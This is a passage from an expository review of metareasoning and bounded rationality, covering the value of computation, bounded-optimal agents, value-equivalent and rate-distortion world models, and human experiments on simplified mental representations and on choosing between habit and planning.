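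It can do better still by using the accurate model to check the rough one. After a favourable report, there is a 37% chance that B is bad. Finding that out would save 4, so the check is worth 1.47, more than its cost of 1.2. After an unfavourable report, the chance that B is good is just under 10%, and the check is worth only 0.48. The company should therefore run the rough model first and the accurate one only if B looks good. This plan gains 5 in 24% of cases, or 1.2 on average. It costs 0.1 plus 38% of 1.2, or about 0.56, for a net gain of 0.64.

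The best plan changes with the value of the cargo, although the models and their prices stay the same:

| Plan | Net gain, payoffs halved | Net gain, original payoffs | Net gain, payoffs times four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough model only | 0.22 | 0.54 | 2.46 |
| Accurate model only | −0.45 | 0.30 | 4.80 |
| Rough model, then accurate if B looks good | 0.04 | 0.64 | 4.24 |

If the payoffs are halved, the check isn't worth running even after a favourable report. With payoffs four times as large, the company would want the check after either report, so the rough model adds nothing. The best choice changes at about 0.8 and 2.1 times the original payoffs, and below 0.16 times no model is worth running.

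A company that ships all three sizes of cargo equally often would gain 1.70 per cargo with only the accurate model, 1.07 with only the rough one, and 1.89 with both. Keeping the rough model is therefore worthwhile if storing and maintaining it costs less than 0.19 per cargo.

The value of running a model also depends on the agent's other options. Hay and colleagues give an example with three actions. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. The agent can find out what either uncertain action is worth, but each investigation subtracts 0.2 from its payoff. If the known action is worth 0, the agent should investigate the first action. If it is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, because the known action is a good replacement if the second turns out badly. An agent therefore can't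 use a fixed ranking of its models to decide which to run first.

Hay and colleagues also prove that the average number of computations an ideal agent performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the shipping example, perfect information is worth 1.5, so if each computation cost 0.1, the best plan would average no more than 15 computations. A single decision can take many more. If the results keep cancelling out, each further computation may still be worth its cost, and even an ideal agent's total computation cost can exceed what the decision was worth.

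### Bounded optimality and resource-rationality

These calculations judge one decision at a time. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that finding the best computations for a decision is often harder than the decision itself. They propose judging the agent's whole program instead. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that its machine could run would do better, on average, in the situations it will face:

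$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the finite set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments with their probabilities. $V$ is the expected utility of what actually happens when the machine runs program $l$. The formula needs no separate penalty for thinking time, because $V$ already includes the effects of any delay. A chess program that finds perfect moves but runs out of time loses the game. Since the set of programs is finite, at least one of them is as good as any other, so a real machine can always meet this standard, though finding that program may be extremely hard.

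Russell and Subramanian did find it for a simple kind of agent, one that runs a fixed sequence of decision procedures and uses the best answer it has when time is up. In some cases, one procedure is enough. If the deadline is known and never changes, the agent needs only the best procedure that finishes in time. If an answer loses a fixed amount of value for each second it takes, the agent needs only the procedure whose answer has the most value left when it finishes.

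Having several procedures is useful when the agent doesn't know how long it has. Suppose a deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. A quick procedure takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.5, and a careful one takes 6 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.9. The quick one alone yields 0.40 on average, and the careful one alone yields 0.36. Running the quick one and then the careful one yields 0.48, because the agent still has the quick answer if the deadline interrupts the careful procedure.

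Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters and has to finish each one before the next arrives. It could use any of 40 neural networks, and they assumed that accuracy rises with running time, steeply at first. At the best speed for the machine, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times became more irregular. The sequence does better because it starts with a quick reading, so the machine rejects fewer letters unread. That reason is general, but the 7% depends on the assumed accuracy curve.

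Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same standard to people. They define a resource-rational mind as the one that would do best over a lifetime among all the minds a given brain could support. Nobody can calculate that, so they divide life into separate episodes and score each *heuristic*, or mental procedure, that a person could use in one of them:

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}_B}\Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}(t_h,\rho,\lambda)]\Big).$$

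The set $\mathcal{H}_B$ contains the heuristics that brain $B$ can carry out. Heuristic $h$ takes time $t_h$ and ties up an amount $\rho$ of memory and attention. The rate $\lambda$ is how much the person gives up by not using those resources for something else. A heuristic is *resource-rational* if it gets the best result after subtracting this loss.

A resource-rational score subtracts an explicit amount for thinking, whereas bounded optimality accounts for thinking through its effects on what happens to the agent. The shipping company's net gains are resource-rational scores because we assigned the models costs of 1.2 and 0.1. To find a bounded-optimal program for the company, we would have to work out how every possible program would perform on the company's computers over all its future business.

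Bounded optimality is a goal for engineers, who can choose an agent's program, while Lieder and Griffiths offer resource-rational analysis mainly as a method for explaining how people think. Researchers assume some mental limits, derive the best heuristic under those limits, compare it with what people do, and revise the assumptions if the two don't match. With enough revisions, almost any behaviour could count as resource-rational, so the method is most convincing when researchers measure the limits independently. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

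### When choosing a model costs more than running it

The best plan for the shipping company gains 0.64, while running the rough model and trusting it gains 0.54. If the effort of the arithmetic needed to find the better plan is worth more than 0.10, the company should skip it. The company could first estimate whether the arithmetic is worth doing, but the estimate also takes effort, and so does deciding whether to make it. This is the *metareasoning regress*. Horvitz noted in 1987 that designers have to stop it by limiting the effort that goes into metareasoning, using a limit found by trial or by rule of thumb.

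*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) shows how hard the choice can be even without the regress. In its example, a newspaper company has to plan delivery routes in three cities before 5 a.m., and it knows exactly how much each extra hour of computing on each city will save. With five hours available, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third, which saves 4. One extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't find the best plan by making small adjustments to a good one.

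They prove that the general version of this problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take time that grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. The problem is easy if each extra hour brings less improvement than the hour before, but many algorithms have a set-up phase in which nothing improves. Choosing which of several actions to evaluate next is also hard in this sense, even when the agent can test each action only once and its value can only be −1, 0 or 1.

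More encouragingly, *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) proves that ideal metareasoning about planning is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. But this is little help to an agent that wants to avoid the full planning, and the paper also concludes that ideal metareasoning is impractical. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), an agent that reasons well will probably do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it uses more computation to reach the same answer. A small amount of metareasoning can be better than either perfect metareasoning or none.

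The usual way to limit reasoning about which model to run is to look only one step ahead. The agent values each computation as if it had to act immediately afterwards, and it stops when none is worth its cost. In the shipping example, this method finds the best plan. The agent runs the rough model first because its one-step value is 0.54, compared with 0.30 for the accurate model. If the rough model gives a favourable report, the agent then runs the accurate model, which is now worth 0.27 more than it costs.

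Looking one step ahead misses computations that are useful only in combination. Suppose the company has a single model that is right 60% of the time, costs 0.01 per run and makes independent errors on each run. One favourable report raises B's average value to only 9.5, which isn't enough to make the company switch from A, so the one-step value of running the model is negative and the company stops. Two favourable reports would raise B's average value to 10.4. Running the model once, and again if the first report is favourable, would gain about 0.08 after costs. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever a one-step agent decides to compute, an ideal agent would too, but the one-step agent often stops too early. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes a compromise in which the agent solves several smaller metareasoning problems,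 each comparing one action with its best alternative.

Another option is to learn a selector from practice. The training takes a lot of computation, but the agent does it in advance and all its later decisions benefit. The learned selector of Callaway and colleagues came close to the best possible performance at deciding when to stop, how to divide computation between options, and how to plan. It was also useful in a simulated emergency, after accounting for the computation needed to run it. Researchers now train language models in a similar way, as in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024). A learned selector is fast, but there is no guarantee that it will choose well on problems unlike those it practised on.

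The standard theory assumes that a computation changes only the agent's beliefs. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies the theory to agents that operate computers, points out that a software tool may click buttons as well as return information. A selector that treats a call to such a tool as pure thinking will leave out some of the call's consequences.

A fixed rule takes the least effort when the agent has to decide. The shipping company could work out the changeover points once and from then on look only at the value of the cargo. Lieder and Griffiths think people mostly rely on such rules, which evolution, learning and development have already produced. But a fixed rule can become wrong when conditions change. If the rough model's accuracy fell from 80% to 60% and the company kept acting on its results, it would lose 0.32 on each original-size cargo compared with choosing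 A without running any model.

Russell and Subramanian found a fixed rule that works for any deadline. The agent runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, until time is up. On a machine four times as fast, this sequence does at least as well as a program designed for the actual pattern of deadlines. The agent therefore needs no metareasoning about time, only a signal that the deadline has arrived, but it can lose up to three quarters of its computing speed.

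Each of these methods gets harder to apply as the number of models grows. Lieder and Griffiths note that having a different heuristic for every situation would take far too many resources, partly because it is hard to choose between them. An extra model is worth keeping only if it improves decisions enough to justify the added work of storing it and choosing among more models. People may avoid some of this work by building a simplified model piece by piece as they plan, rather than choosing a finished one. Psychologists have tested this idea in experiments.

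### Models that leave out what doesn't affect decisions

So far the agent has had its models ready to run, but it first had to learn them, using limited time and memory that it could have used to learn something else. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that an agent with limited capacity should learn a model that gives the right values for planning, even if the model gets much of the world wrong. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that the usual approach, training a model to predict as much as possible, ignores what the model is for and can waste effort on irrelevant details.

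Their definition rests on the *Bellman update*, the basic step in many planning methods:

$$\mathcal{B}^{\pi}V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\Big].$$

A Bellman update estimates how good a state $s$ is for an agent that follows a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions. The estimate is the immediate reward $r$ plus the average value $V$ of the possible next states $s'$. The model supplies the reward and the probabilities of those states. Two models are *value equivalent* if they produce the same updates for every policy in a given set and every value function $V$ in another.

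If the driver turns left on her way to the station, half the time she ends up on a clear street, 10 minutes away, and half the time she ends up behind a tram, 14 minutes away. In a simpler model, a left turn always leads to a street 12 minutes from the station. No such street exists, but the simpler model gives the same answer if she only wants to keep her average journey time short.

Now suppose the train leaves in 13 minutes. If she turns left, she has a 50% chance of catching it, but under the simpler model she is certain to catch it. The two models give the same average journey time but different chances of catching the train, so whether a false model is safe to use depends on the goal. Grimm and colleagues prove that the more policies and value functions a model has to serve, the fewer models qualify. If it has to serve all of them, only the true model qualifies. This fits Richens and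 colleagues' theorem that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have an accurate model.

Exact equivalence may still be too much to learn. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) describe an agent that can learn only some of the facts about its environment and has to choose which. They use *rate-distortion theory*, the mathematics of compressing data when some loss is acceptable. Just as a compressed photograph leaves out detail that viewers would hardly notice, the agent's model leaves out detail that would hardly affect its plans.

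For a true environment $M^*$ and a simplified one $\widetilde M$, the *distortion* $d(M^*,\widetilde M)$ is the largest squared difference between their Bellman updates. The *rate* is the mutual information $\mathbb{I}(M^*;\widetilde M)$, which is the amount of information about the real environment that the simplified one retains. The least information that keeps the expected distortion within a limit $D$ is

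$$\mathcal{R}(D)=\inf_{\widetilde M:\ \mathbb{E}[d(M^*,\widetilde M)]\le D}\mathbb{I}(M^*;\widetilde M).$$

The algorithm works in episodes. At the start of each one, the agent samples a possible environment from its current beliefs, compresses it, and finds the best policy for the compressed version. It follows that policy for the episode and then updates its beliefs about the real environment.

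### How much a simplified model can cost

The *regret* of an agent is the reward it misses by not following the best policy from the start. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret of their agent is at most

$$\sqrt{\overline{\Gamma}\,K\,\mathcal{R}(D)}+2KH\sqrt{D},$$

with $\mathcal{R}(D)$ calculated from the agent's beliefs before it starts.

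The square root on the left covers what the agent loses while learning the simplified environment. The less there is to learn, the smaller this loss. $\overline{\Gamma}$ is an upper limit on the *information ratio*, which is the square of the expected regret in an episode divided by the information the agent gains in it. A low ratio means the agent learns a lot from each mistake. Because the learning loss grows only with the square root of $K$, its average per episode shrinks over time.

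The other term, $2KH\sqrt{D}$, covers the loss from planning with a simplified model of the world. This loss can be as much as $2H\sqrt{D}$ in every episode, and that limit never shrinks, because further experience can't restore detail the agent has chosen to leave out.

Suppose $H=10$ and $\overline{\Gamma}=100$, and that describing the full environment takes a million units of information, while a simplified version with $D=0.0001$ takes 100. Over 10,000 episodes, the bound on the agent's loss is $10{,}000+2{,}000=12{,}000$ if it learns the simplified version. If it learns everything, the bound is a million, which guarantees nothing because the agent can lose at most 100,000 in that time. Learning everything gives the lower bound only after about 2.5 billion episodes. These are limits on the loss, not predictions of it, but they show why how much detail an agent should learn depends on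 how long it will live.

The same result covers an agent that knows its capacity instead of its tolerance for error. If it can hold $R$ units of information, $R$ replaces $\mathcal{R}(D)$, and the smallest distortion possible with that much information replaces $D$. A larger capacity raises the bound on learning losses and lowers the permanent loss.

Arumugam and Van Roy assume that $\overline{\Gamma}$ exists and leave the proof to later work. They also leave open how to run the method in large environments. More seriously, their agent compresses an environment drawn from its beliefs about the full one, and an agent with too little memory for the full environment may not have room for those beliefs either. The theory also measures information but not running time, which AIXI's weights leave out too.

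The gap between information and effort also appears in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023), which penalizes an agent according to how closely its actions depend on its beliefs. The paper simulated a choice between three options with average expected rewards of −1, 0 and 1. When the penalty was small, the agent tried all three to learn about them. When it was moderate, the agent chose only the option that looked best. When it was very large, the agent chose at random, but probably because the calculation ended too soon. Always choosing the option that looks best would use no more information by the paper's measure than choosing at random, and it would earn more.

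The rate-distortion account produces one simplified model at a time, but it gives a reason to have several. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that a model needs no more information, and may need less, when it has to serve fewer policies and value functions. The driver can leave the tram out of her model for average journey times, even though she needs it in her model for catching the train. Splitting one large model into smaller ones for different tasks may therefore give the agent less to handle each time it plans. It may not save memory, because several of the small models may have to store the same facts.

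## Experiments on people: simplified models in planning and prediction

An agent can build a small model when a problem comes up and discard it afterwards, instead of storing a separate one for every task. A woman crossing a dark living room to reach the light switch has to think about the coffee table in her way, but not about the bookcase behind her. Psychologists call a temporary, simplified representation of one problem a *construal*. Hers leaves out the bookcase, so it is false as a description of the room, but she can still use it to reach the switch.

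### Scoring a construal

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) tested whether people form the construals that would serve them best. Participants used arrow keys to move a blue dot through mazes. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with the same cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven blue obstacles that changed from maze to maze. All the obstacles were visible, so participants only had to work out which ones to take into account.

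In the theory under test, *value-guided construal*, a construal $c$ is a subset of the obstacles. The person finds the best plan $\pi_c$ for a maze that contains only those obstacles, then carries out the plan in the real maze, which contains them all. The construal's score, its *value of representation*, is

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|.$$

$U(\pi_c)$ is minus the number of moves the plan takes in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles in the construal. Keeping one more obstacle in mind therefore carries the same penalty as making one more move.

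Suppose a maze has two obstacles, and the goal is 10 moves away by the left-hand route and 12 by the right-hand route. Obstacle A blocks the left-hand route, while obstacle B sits in a corner far from both routes. Someone who ignores both obstacles will go left and get stuck against A, and a plan that never reaches the goal scores about −100. If she considers only A, she goes right, which takes 12 moves and scores roughly −13. Considering B as well lowers the score to −14 without changing her route. The best construal therefore contains only A, which she never goes near but which is the reason she goes right.

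Seven obstacles give 128 possible construals. Ho and colleagues scored each one for every maze and assumed that people are more likely to use those with higher scores. From this they calculated the probability that a participant would have each obstacle in mind.

### What people noticed and remembered

In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes and, after each one, rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the theory's prediction. The result was similar for another 162 people who had to plan the whole route in advance because the obstacles vanished after the first move.

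Ratings of awareness depend on people's reports about their own thoughts, so Ho and colleagues also tested memory directly. They designed four mazes with obstacles like A, which affect the best route but lie far from it. After each maze, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been there. The odds of a correct answer nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in the theory's prediction. In two further experiments, with 167 and 179 people, the obstacles were invisible until the participant moved the mouse over them. The odds that people would uncover an obstacle also roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in the prediction.

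People might remember an obstacle just because they had looked at it or steered past it. To check, Ho and colleagues had new participants look at the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot to appear. Others followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. After the analysis controlled for what these two groups remembered, value-guided construal still helped predict what the planners remembered.

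The analysis also included ten rival predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the start and how often a standard search program ran into it. Value-guided construal was the most useful or second most useful predictor on every measure. In the first two experiments, an obstacle's distance from the route predicted awareness better. Value-guided construal was the better predictor in the mazes designed to separate relevance from nearness, and in the experiments with hidden obstacles. People therefore seem to attend to obstacles that are relevant to their plan, but nearness also matters.

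Ho and colleagues did not try to explain how people find a good construal. Their own procedure can't be the explanation, because it runs into a version of the metareasoning regress. It makes 128 plans and tries each one in the full maze, which is far more work than planning once with all seven obstacles in mind.

### Adding objects as the simulation reaches them

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a method that avoids the problem. In their *just-in-time model*, a person begins with only the dot, the goal and the central cross in mind, and plans a route. The following loop then repeats until the imagined dot reaches the goal:

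1. **Simulate.** She imagines moving one step along the planned route.
2. **Look ahead.** She checks the next square on the screen for anything in the way.
3. **Encode.** If she finds an obstacle, she adds it to her construal and plans a new route from where she has got to.
4. **Forget.** She may drop an obstacle from memory, and the chance of this grows with the time since it last mattered.

In the maze with two obstacles, she might imagine going left, find A in the way, add it to her construal and turn back towards the right-hand route. She never thinks about B. But planning in this model is partly random, so her initial plan may take the right-hand route, and then she never thinks about A either. Value-guided construal predicts that she will have A in mind in both cases.

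The participant never has to compare construals, because hers is a by-product of a single simulation. The method works only if she can check the imagined move against something more accurate than her construal. Here she can check it against the maze on the screen, one square at a time, without memorising the maze.

Chen and colleagues fitted both theories to all nine sets of measurements from Ho and colleagues' experiments, and the just-in-time model correlated better with people's responses in every set. They also tested the two theories on a task in which participants see a ball above a board of fixed obstacles and predict where it will land. For this task, the just-in-time model simulates the ball with slightly random physics and adds an obstacle to the construal when the simulated ball comes close to it.

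In one version, 220 people clicked ten times on the places where they thought the ball might land. On a third of the trials, they then had to say which of two positions an obstacle had occupied. Chen and colleagues tested another 50 people on boards where the theories make different predictions. The researchers divided the ground into five buckets and asked which one the ball would fall into. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles, but would have landed in the same bucket without them. It had only about an even chance of hitting others, but hitting one of those would change which bucket it landed in. Value-guided construal predicts that people will remember the obstacles that can change where the ball lands. The just-in-time model predicts better memory for the obstacles the ball always hits, because they appear in every simulation.

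The table gives the correlation between each theory's prediction for an obstacle and the average response to it:

| Task | People | Just-in-time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering obstacles in four mazes | 78 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovering hidden obstacles, original 12 mazes | 167 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovering hidden obstacles, four mazes | 179 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Remembering obstacles, falling ball | 220 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
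| Falling ball, boards on which the theories disagree | 50 | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The memory results from the mazes hardly distinguish the theories, because their predictions there correlate at 0.95. The theories differ much more when obstacles are hidden, but that task suits the just-in-time model. Participants can't tell whether a hidden obstacle matters until they uncover it, so they can't uncover only the ones that matter.

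The last row of the table is the best evidence. People remembered the obstacles that the ball was sure to hit, even though those obstacles made no difference to the answer. Value-guided construal predicted the reverse. Ho and colleagues had not applied their theory to falling balls, so the version that failed is Chen and colleagues' adaptation of it. The failure still makes sense, because a person can't know that an obstacle is irrelevant to the outcome until she has simulated the ball hitting it, and by then it is already in her construal.

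Two more experiments, each with 100 people, checked that participants were remembering what they had simulated and not just what they had looked at. In one, the ball would pass straight through some obstacles, and people remembered those less well. The other added teleporters, which move the ball from an entrance to an exit. Swapping the entrance and the exit leaves the picture almost the same but changes which obstacles the ball will hit. People picked the right position for 69% of the obstacles the ball would hit, and did no better than chance on the rest.

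### When a simplified model saves effort

Whether building a construal is worthwhile depends on which resource is scarce. Chen and colleagues compared four ways of planning in 40 randomly generated mazes: the just-in-time model, value-guided construal, planning with every obstacle, and planning with a random selection of them. They scored each method $A$ by

$$V(A)=\mathbb{E}[U(A)]-\alpha\,C_{\text{computation}}(A)-\beta\,C_{\text{representation}}(A),$$

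where $U$ is minus the length of the route, the computation cost counts the positions that the method examines while searching, and the representation cost counts the obstacles in the construal. They then varied the prices $\alpha$ and $\beta$ over a wide range.

The just-in-time model performed best under most combinations of penalties for computation and representation. Value-guided construal performed best only when there was no penalty for computation and a low penalty for representation. Planning with every obstacle performed best when the penalty for computation was high and the penalty for representation was low, probably because the just-in-time model plans again each time it encounters an obstacle, while a planner that represents the full maze plans once. Using a simplified model can therefore take more computation than using a complete one. In these mazes, its main advantage is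 that it puts less into memory.

The just-in-time model also represented fewer obstacles, on average, than value-guided construal did. In one maze, the best-scoring construal contained every obstacle, but the just-in-time model included only about half of them, because its simulated routes usually didn't run into the others. The scoring formula favours the just-in-time model in one respect, because it doesn't count the effort of looking at the screen. Looking ahead would take a lot of effort for someone who had to walk around a building to check for obstacles.

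Both tasks are also simpler than most everyday tasks. Nothing moves except the dot or the ball, objects affect it only when they are nearby, and the whole scene stays in view. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone crossing her home town may start from landmarks she remembers from earlier trips and use the just-in-time method only for the details.

### Habit or planning

People also choose between entire methods of deciding. A commuter who takes the same route home every evening can drive it by habit. If she has promised to buy milk, she has to plan a route instead, because by habit she would drive past the turning for the shop.

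Reinforcement learning researchers call planning "model-based" and habit "model-free". A planner predicts what each action will lead to, step by step, and adds up the rewards. A habitual agent stores one number for each action in each situation, based on how well that action has tended to turn out. This number is still a world-model in the broad sense, because it predicts how much reward will follow. But it contains no information about where the reward comes from, so it can't change when the reward loses its value.

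In experiments, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill before the test. Rats press the lever less if their training was moderate, but keep pressing if it was long. Even after long training, though, rats respond to the change if they have learned two actions that each bring a different food.

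Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain this pattern by proposing that the brain runs both methods, estimates how uncertain each one's prediction is, and acts on the more certain one. Planning controls behavior early in training because it gets more out of a few experiences. With practice the stored numbers become reliable, while planning still adds some error at each step because a brain can't search through every possible future, so habit takes over. When there are two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so planning stays in control. Simulations of the two methods reproduced all of these results.

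In this theory, the choice between planning and the other method depends only on their accuracy. The limits on a brain's computation make planning less accurate, but the time and effort it takes don't otherwise affect the choice. If people also weigh that time and effort against the benefits of planning, they should plan more when there is more to gain from it, even if neither method has become more accurate.

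### Raising the stakes

Psychologists' standard task for measuring how much people plan was unsuitable for testing this. Participants chose one of two spaceships, each of which usually flew to its own planet but went to the other one 30% of the time, and then looked for treasure on the planet where they landed. When a rare flight leads to treasure, a person acting from habit tends to take the same spaceship again, while a person who plans tends to take the other one, because it usually goes to that planet. The pattern of choices therefore shows how much a person is planning. But Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found that planning brings no more treasure than habit in this task. Across 197 participants, the correlation between planning and reward was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

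In a new task, designed so that planning does increase reward, each round starts in one of two places. From either place, the participant can go to the same two destinations, whose rewards drift over time. A planner who finds a good reward will return to that destination from both starting places, while someone acting on habit has to learn which destination is better separately for each starting place. Among 184 people, the correlation between planning and reward was 0.55.

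Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, then varied the stakes in both tasks. At the start of each round, participants learned whether its rewards would be normal or five times as large. They planned more when the stakes were high in the new task, but the stakes made no difference to how much they planned in the spaceship task.

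This is what the value of computation implies. If planning earns an extra 2 pence a round and takes effort worth 4 pence, it isn't worthwhile, but at five times the stakes it earns an extra 10 pence and becomes worthwhile. In the spaceship task planning earns nothing extra, so raising the stakes gives no more reason to plan. A rule of thumb such as "think harder when there is more money" would have increased planning in both tasks. Daw and colleagues' selector can't explain the result either, because multiplying the rewards by five doesn't change how certain either method's predictions are.

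Other researchers have replicated the effect of stakes. In *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*, the data were about seven million times more probable if stakes affect planning than if they don't. When participants also had to keep relearning which choice led where, they planned less, and the evidence for an effect of stakes was weaker, with the data only about 19 times more probable if there was one. *Incentives boost model based control across a range of severity* reports the effect among 839 people recruited online, with varying psychiatric symptoms.

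Whether people plan depends on the effort as well as the reward. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a review by Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), describes an experiment in which people did the spaceship task while holding two numbers in memory. On those rounds, they relied on habit and showed almost no sign of planning. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, the same three researchers made planning more demanding while keeping the rewards for accuracy the same, and concluded that people count the complexity against planning.

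High stakes don't improve every kind of control. People tend to act more readily when they expect a reward and hold back when they expect a punishment, even when the task calls for the opposite. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, a preregistered study of 55 people, found that larger stakes made participants slower but no better at resisting these biases.

### Learning which method to use

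In the stakes experiments, researchers told participants the size of the reward, but people seldom get such a clear signal. *When models matter* (2026) shows that they can learn a less obvious one from experience. The researchers used the task with two starting places and varied how often the starting place changed between rounds. Planning is more useful when it changes often, because only a planner applies what she learned from one starting place to the other. Without being told that planning was useful, people who had practised with frequent changes planned more in a later test than people who had practised with frequent repetitions.

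Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain avoids the metareasoning regress by choosing between methods through a kind of habit. In their account, it keeps a running record of how much reward each method has brought in a given task, subtracts an amount for effort, and uses the method with the better record.

Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, extend the idea from two methods to any number of mental strategies. In their theory, people learn to use easily seen features of a problem to predict how well each strategy will do on it. For example, a shopper who wants to know whether she can pay for her basket with a £20 note can add up the exact prices or round each one to the nearest pound. After enough trips, she learns that rounding is quick and nearly always right when the basket is almost empty or very full, but unreliable when the total is close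 to £20. She can then choose a strategy by glancing at the basket, without trying both.

Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe choosing a strategy as a *contextual bandit*, a learning problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, sees only that option's result, and learns which option suits which circumstances. An agent that always used its favourite strategy would never find out that another had become better, so it has to try the others occasionally.

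Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, first applied the theory to computers. They built a program that chose between methods of sorting a list, and it outperformed the existing ways of making that choice. They then used the theory to model people. In the 2017 paper, Lieder and Griffiths use it to explain classic findings about which strategies people choose, and they conclude that people gradually learn to use fallible heuristics more rationally. On this view, a person may choose badly on an unfamiliar problem but well after practice with many similar ones, so an experiment that tests people only once could underestimate how well they can learn to choose.

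### Can these theories fail?

The worry that almost any behaviour could count as resource-rational applies to all of these explanations, since they depend on costs that nobody can observe directly. If a participant ignores both obstacles in the two-obstacle maze and gets stuck, she scores −100 by Ho and colleagues' formula. She could have scored −13, so she has chosen badly. But a researcher could propose that attending to A is very tiring and give it a cost of 90. Keeping A in mind would then score −102, so ignoring both obstacles would count as rational.

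Ho and colleagues limited this freedom in advance. They set the penalty for keeping an obstacle in mind at one move in every maze, fixed the amount of randomness in people's choices, and preregistered their predictions. The comparison with ten rival predictors also helps, because fitting the data is weak evidence for a theory if a simpler one fits equally well. But the researchers didn't measure the penalty, and the experiments don't show that keeping an obstacle in mind takes as much effort as pressing a key to move. In a later analysis, they also tried 300 combinations of settings for each measure and reported the best, which is weaker evidence than the preregistered tests.

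The maze results of Chen and colleagues have a similar weakness, since they fitted the just-in-time model separately to each measure. In six of the nine fits, the weight on the estimated distance to the goal was negative. Taken literally, this means that the simulated planner was more likely to examine squares farther from the goal, which is an implausible way to plan a route. The falling-ball experiments are more convincing. Chen and colleagues set the randomness of the simulated physics using the answers of a separate group of 50 people, who judged how likely the ball was to hit each obstacle. They then kept every setting unchanged for the boards on which the theories disagree. Value-guided construal therefore could not be refitted to those boards, and it failed on them.

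That failure shows that a particular theory of this kind is testable. It doesn't count against the general idea that people make rational use of limited resources, because the just-in-time model shares that idea and differs only in its account of mental effort. Value-guided construal includes the effort of keeping obstacles in mind but not the effort of choosing them. A critic could say that the general idea survives only because researchers can always revise their account of effort. Such a revision is reasonable if, like this one, it leads to a new prediction that could turn out wrong.

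Adding adjustable quantities makes the problem worse. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) extended value-guided construal with biases towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. With enough freedom in the biases, the theory could fit any pattern of attention, so it matters whether researchers can infer a person's biases from her behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with known biases and tried to recover them from 125 drives each. They did better with a bias about traffic cones, which carried a small penalty for being hit, than with one about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the simulated drivers mostly attended to parked cars whatever their bias, so their driving revealed little about it.

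The stakes experiments avoid much of this difficulty because their main prediction doesn't depend on exactly how much effort planning takes. As long as it takes some, higher stakes should increase planning where it improves results and leave it unchanged where it doesn't. This prediction could easily have failed, with people planning more in both tasks or in neither. The results on reward and punishment are harder to interpret. A defender of the theory could say that resisting those tendencies takes more effort than even the high stakes justified. The experiment can't show whether this is true without a separate measurement of that effort.

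## Experiments on people: old theories that survive better ones

A construal lasts for one problem, but people keep other simplified models through decades of schooling. Children watch the sun cross the sky and conclude that it goes round the Earth, and later they learn that the Earth goes round the sun. Psychologists call the first belief an *intuitive theory*, meaning one that people form before any teaching. They long assumed that learning the scientific theory replaces the intuitive one. If the intuitive theory survives instead, ordinary adults have two incompatible models of the same thing.

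### Timing people's answers

Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested whether old theories survive by timing how quickly people judged statements. Someone who has only the scientific theory should confirm that the Earth revolves around the sun as quickly as she confirms that the moon revolves around the Earth. If she still has her childhood theory as well, the two theories conflict on the first statement, and she should take longer to confirm it.

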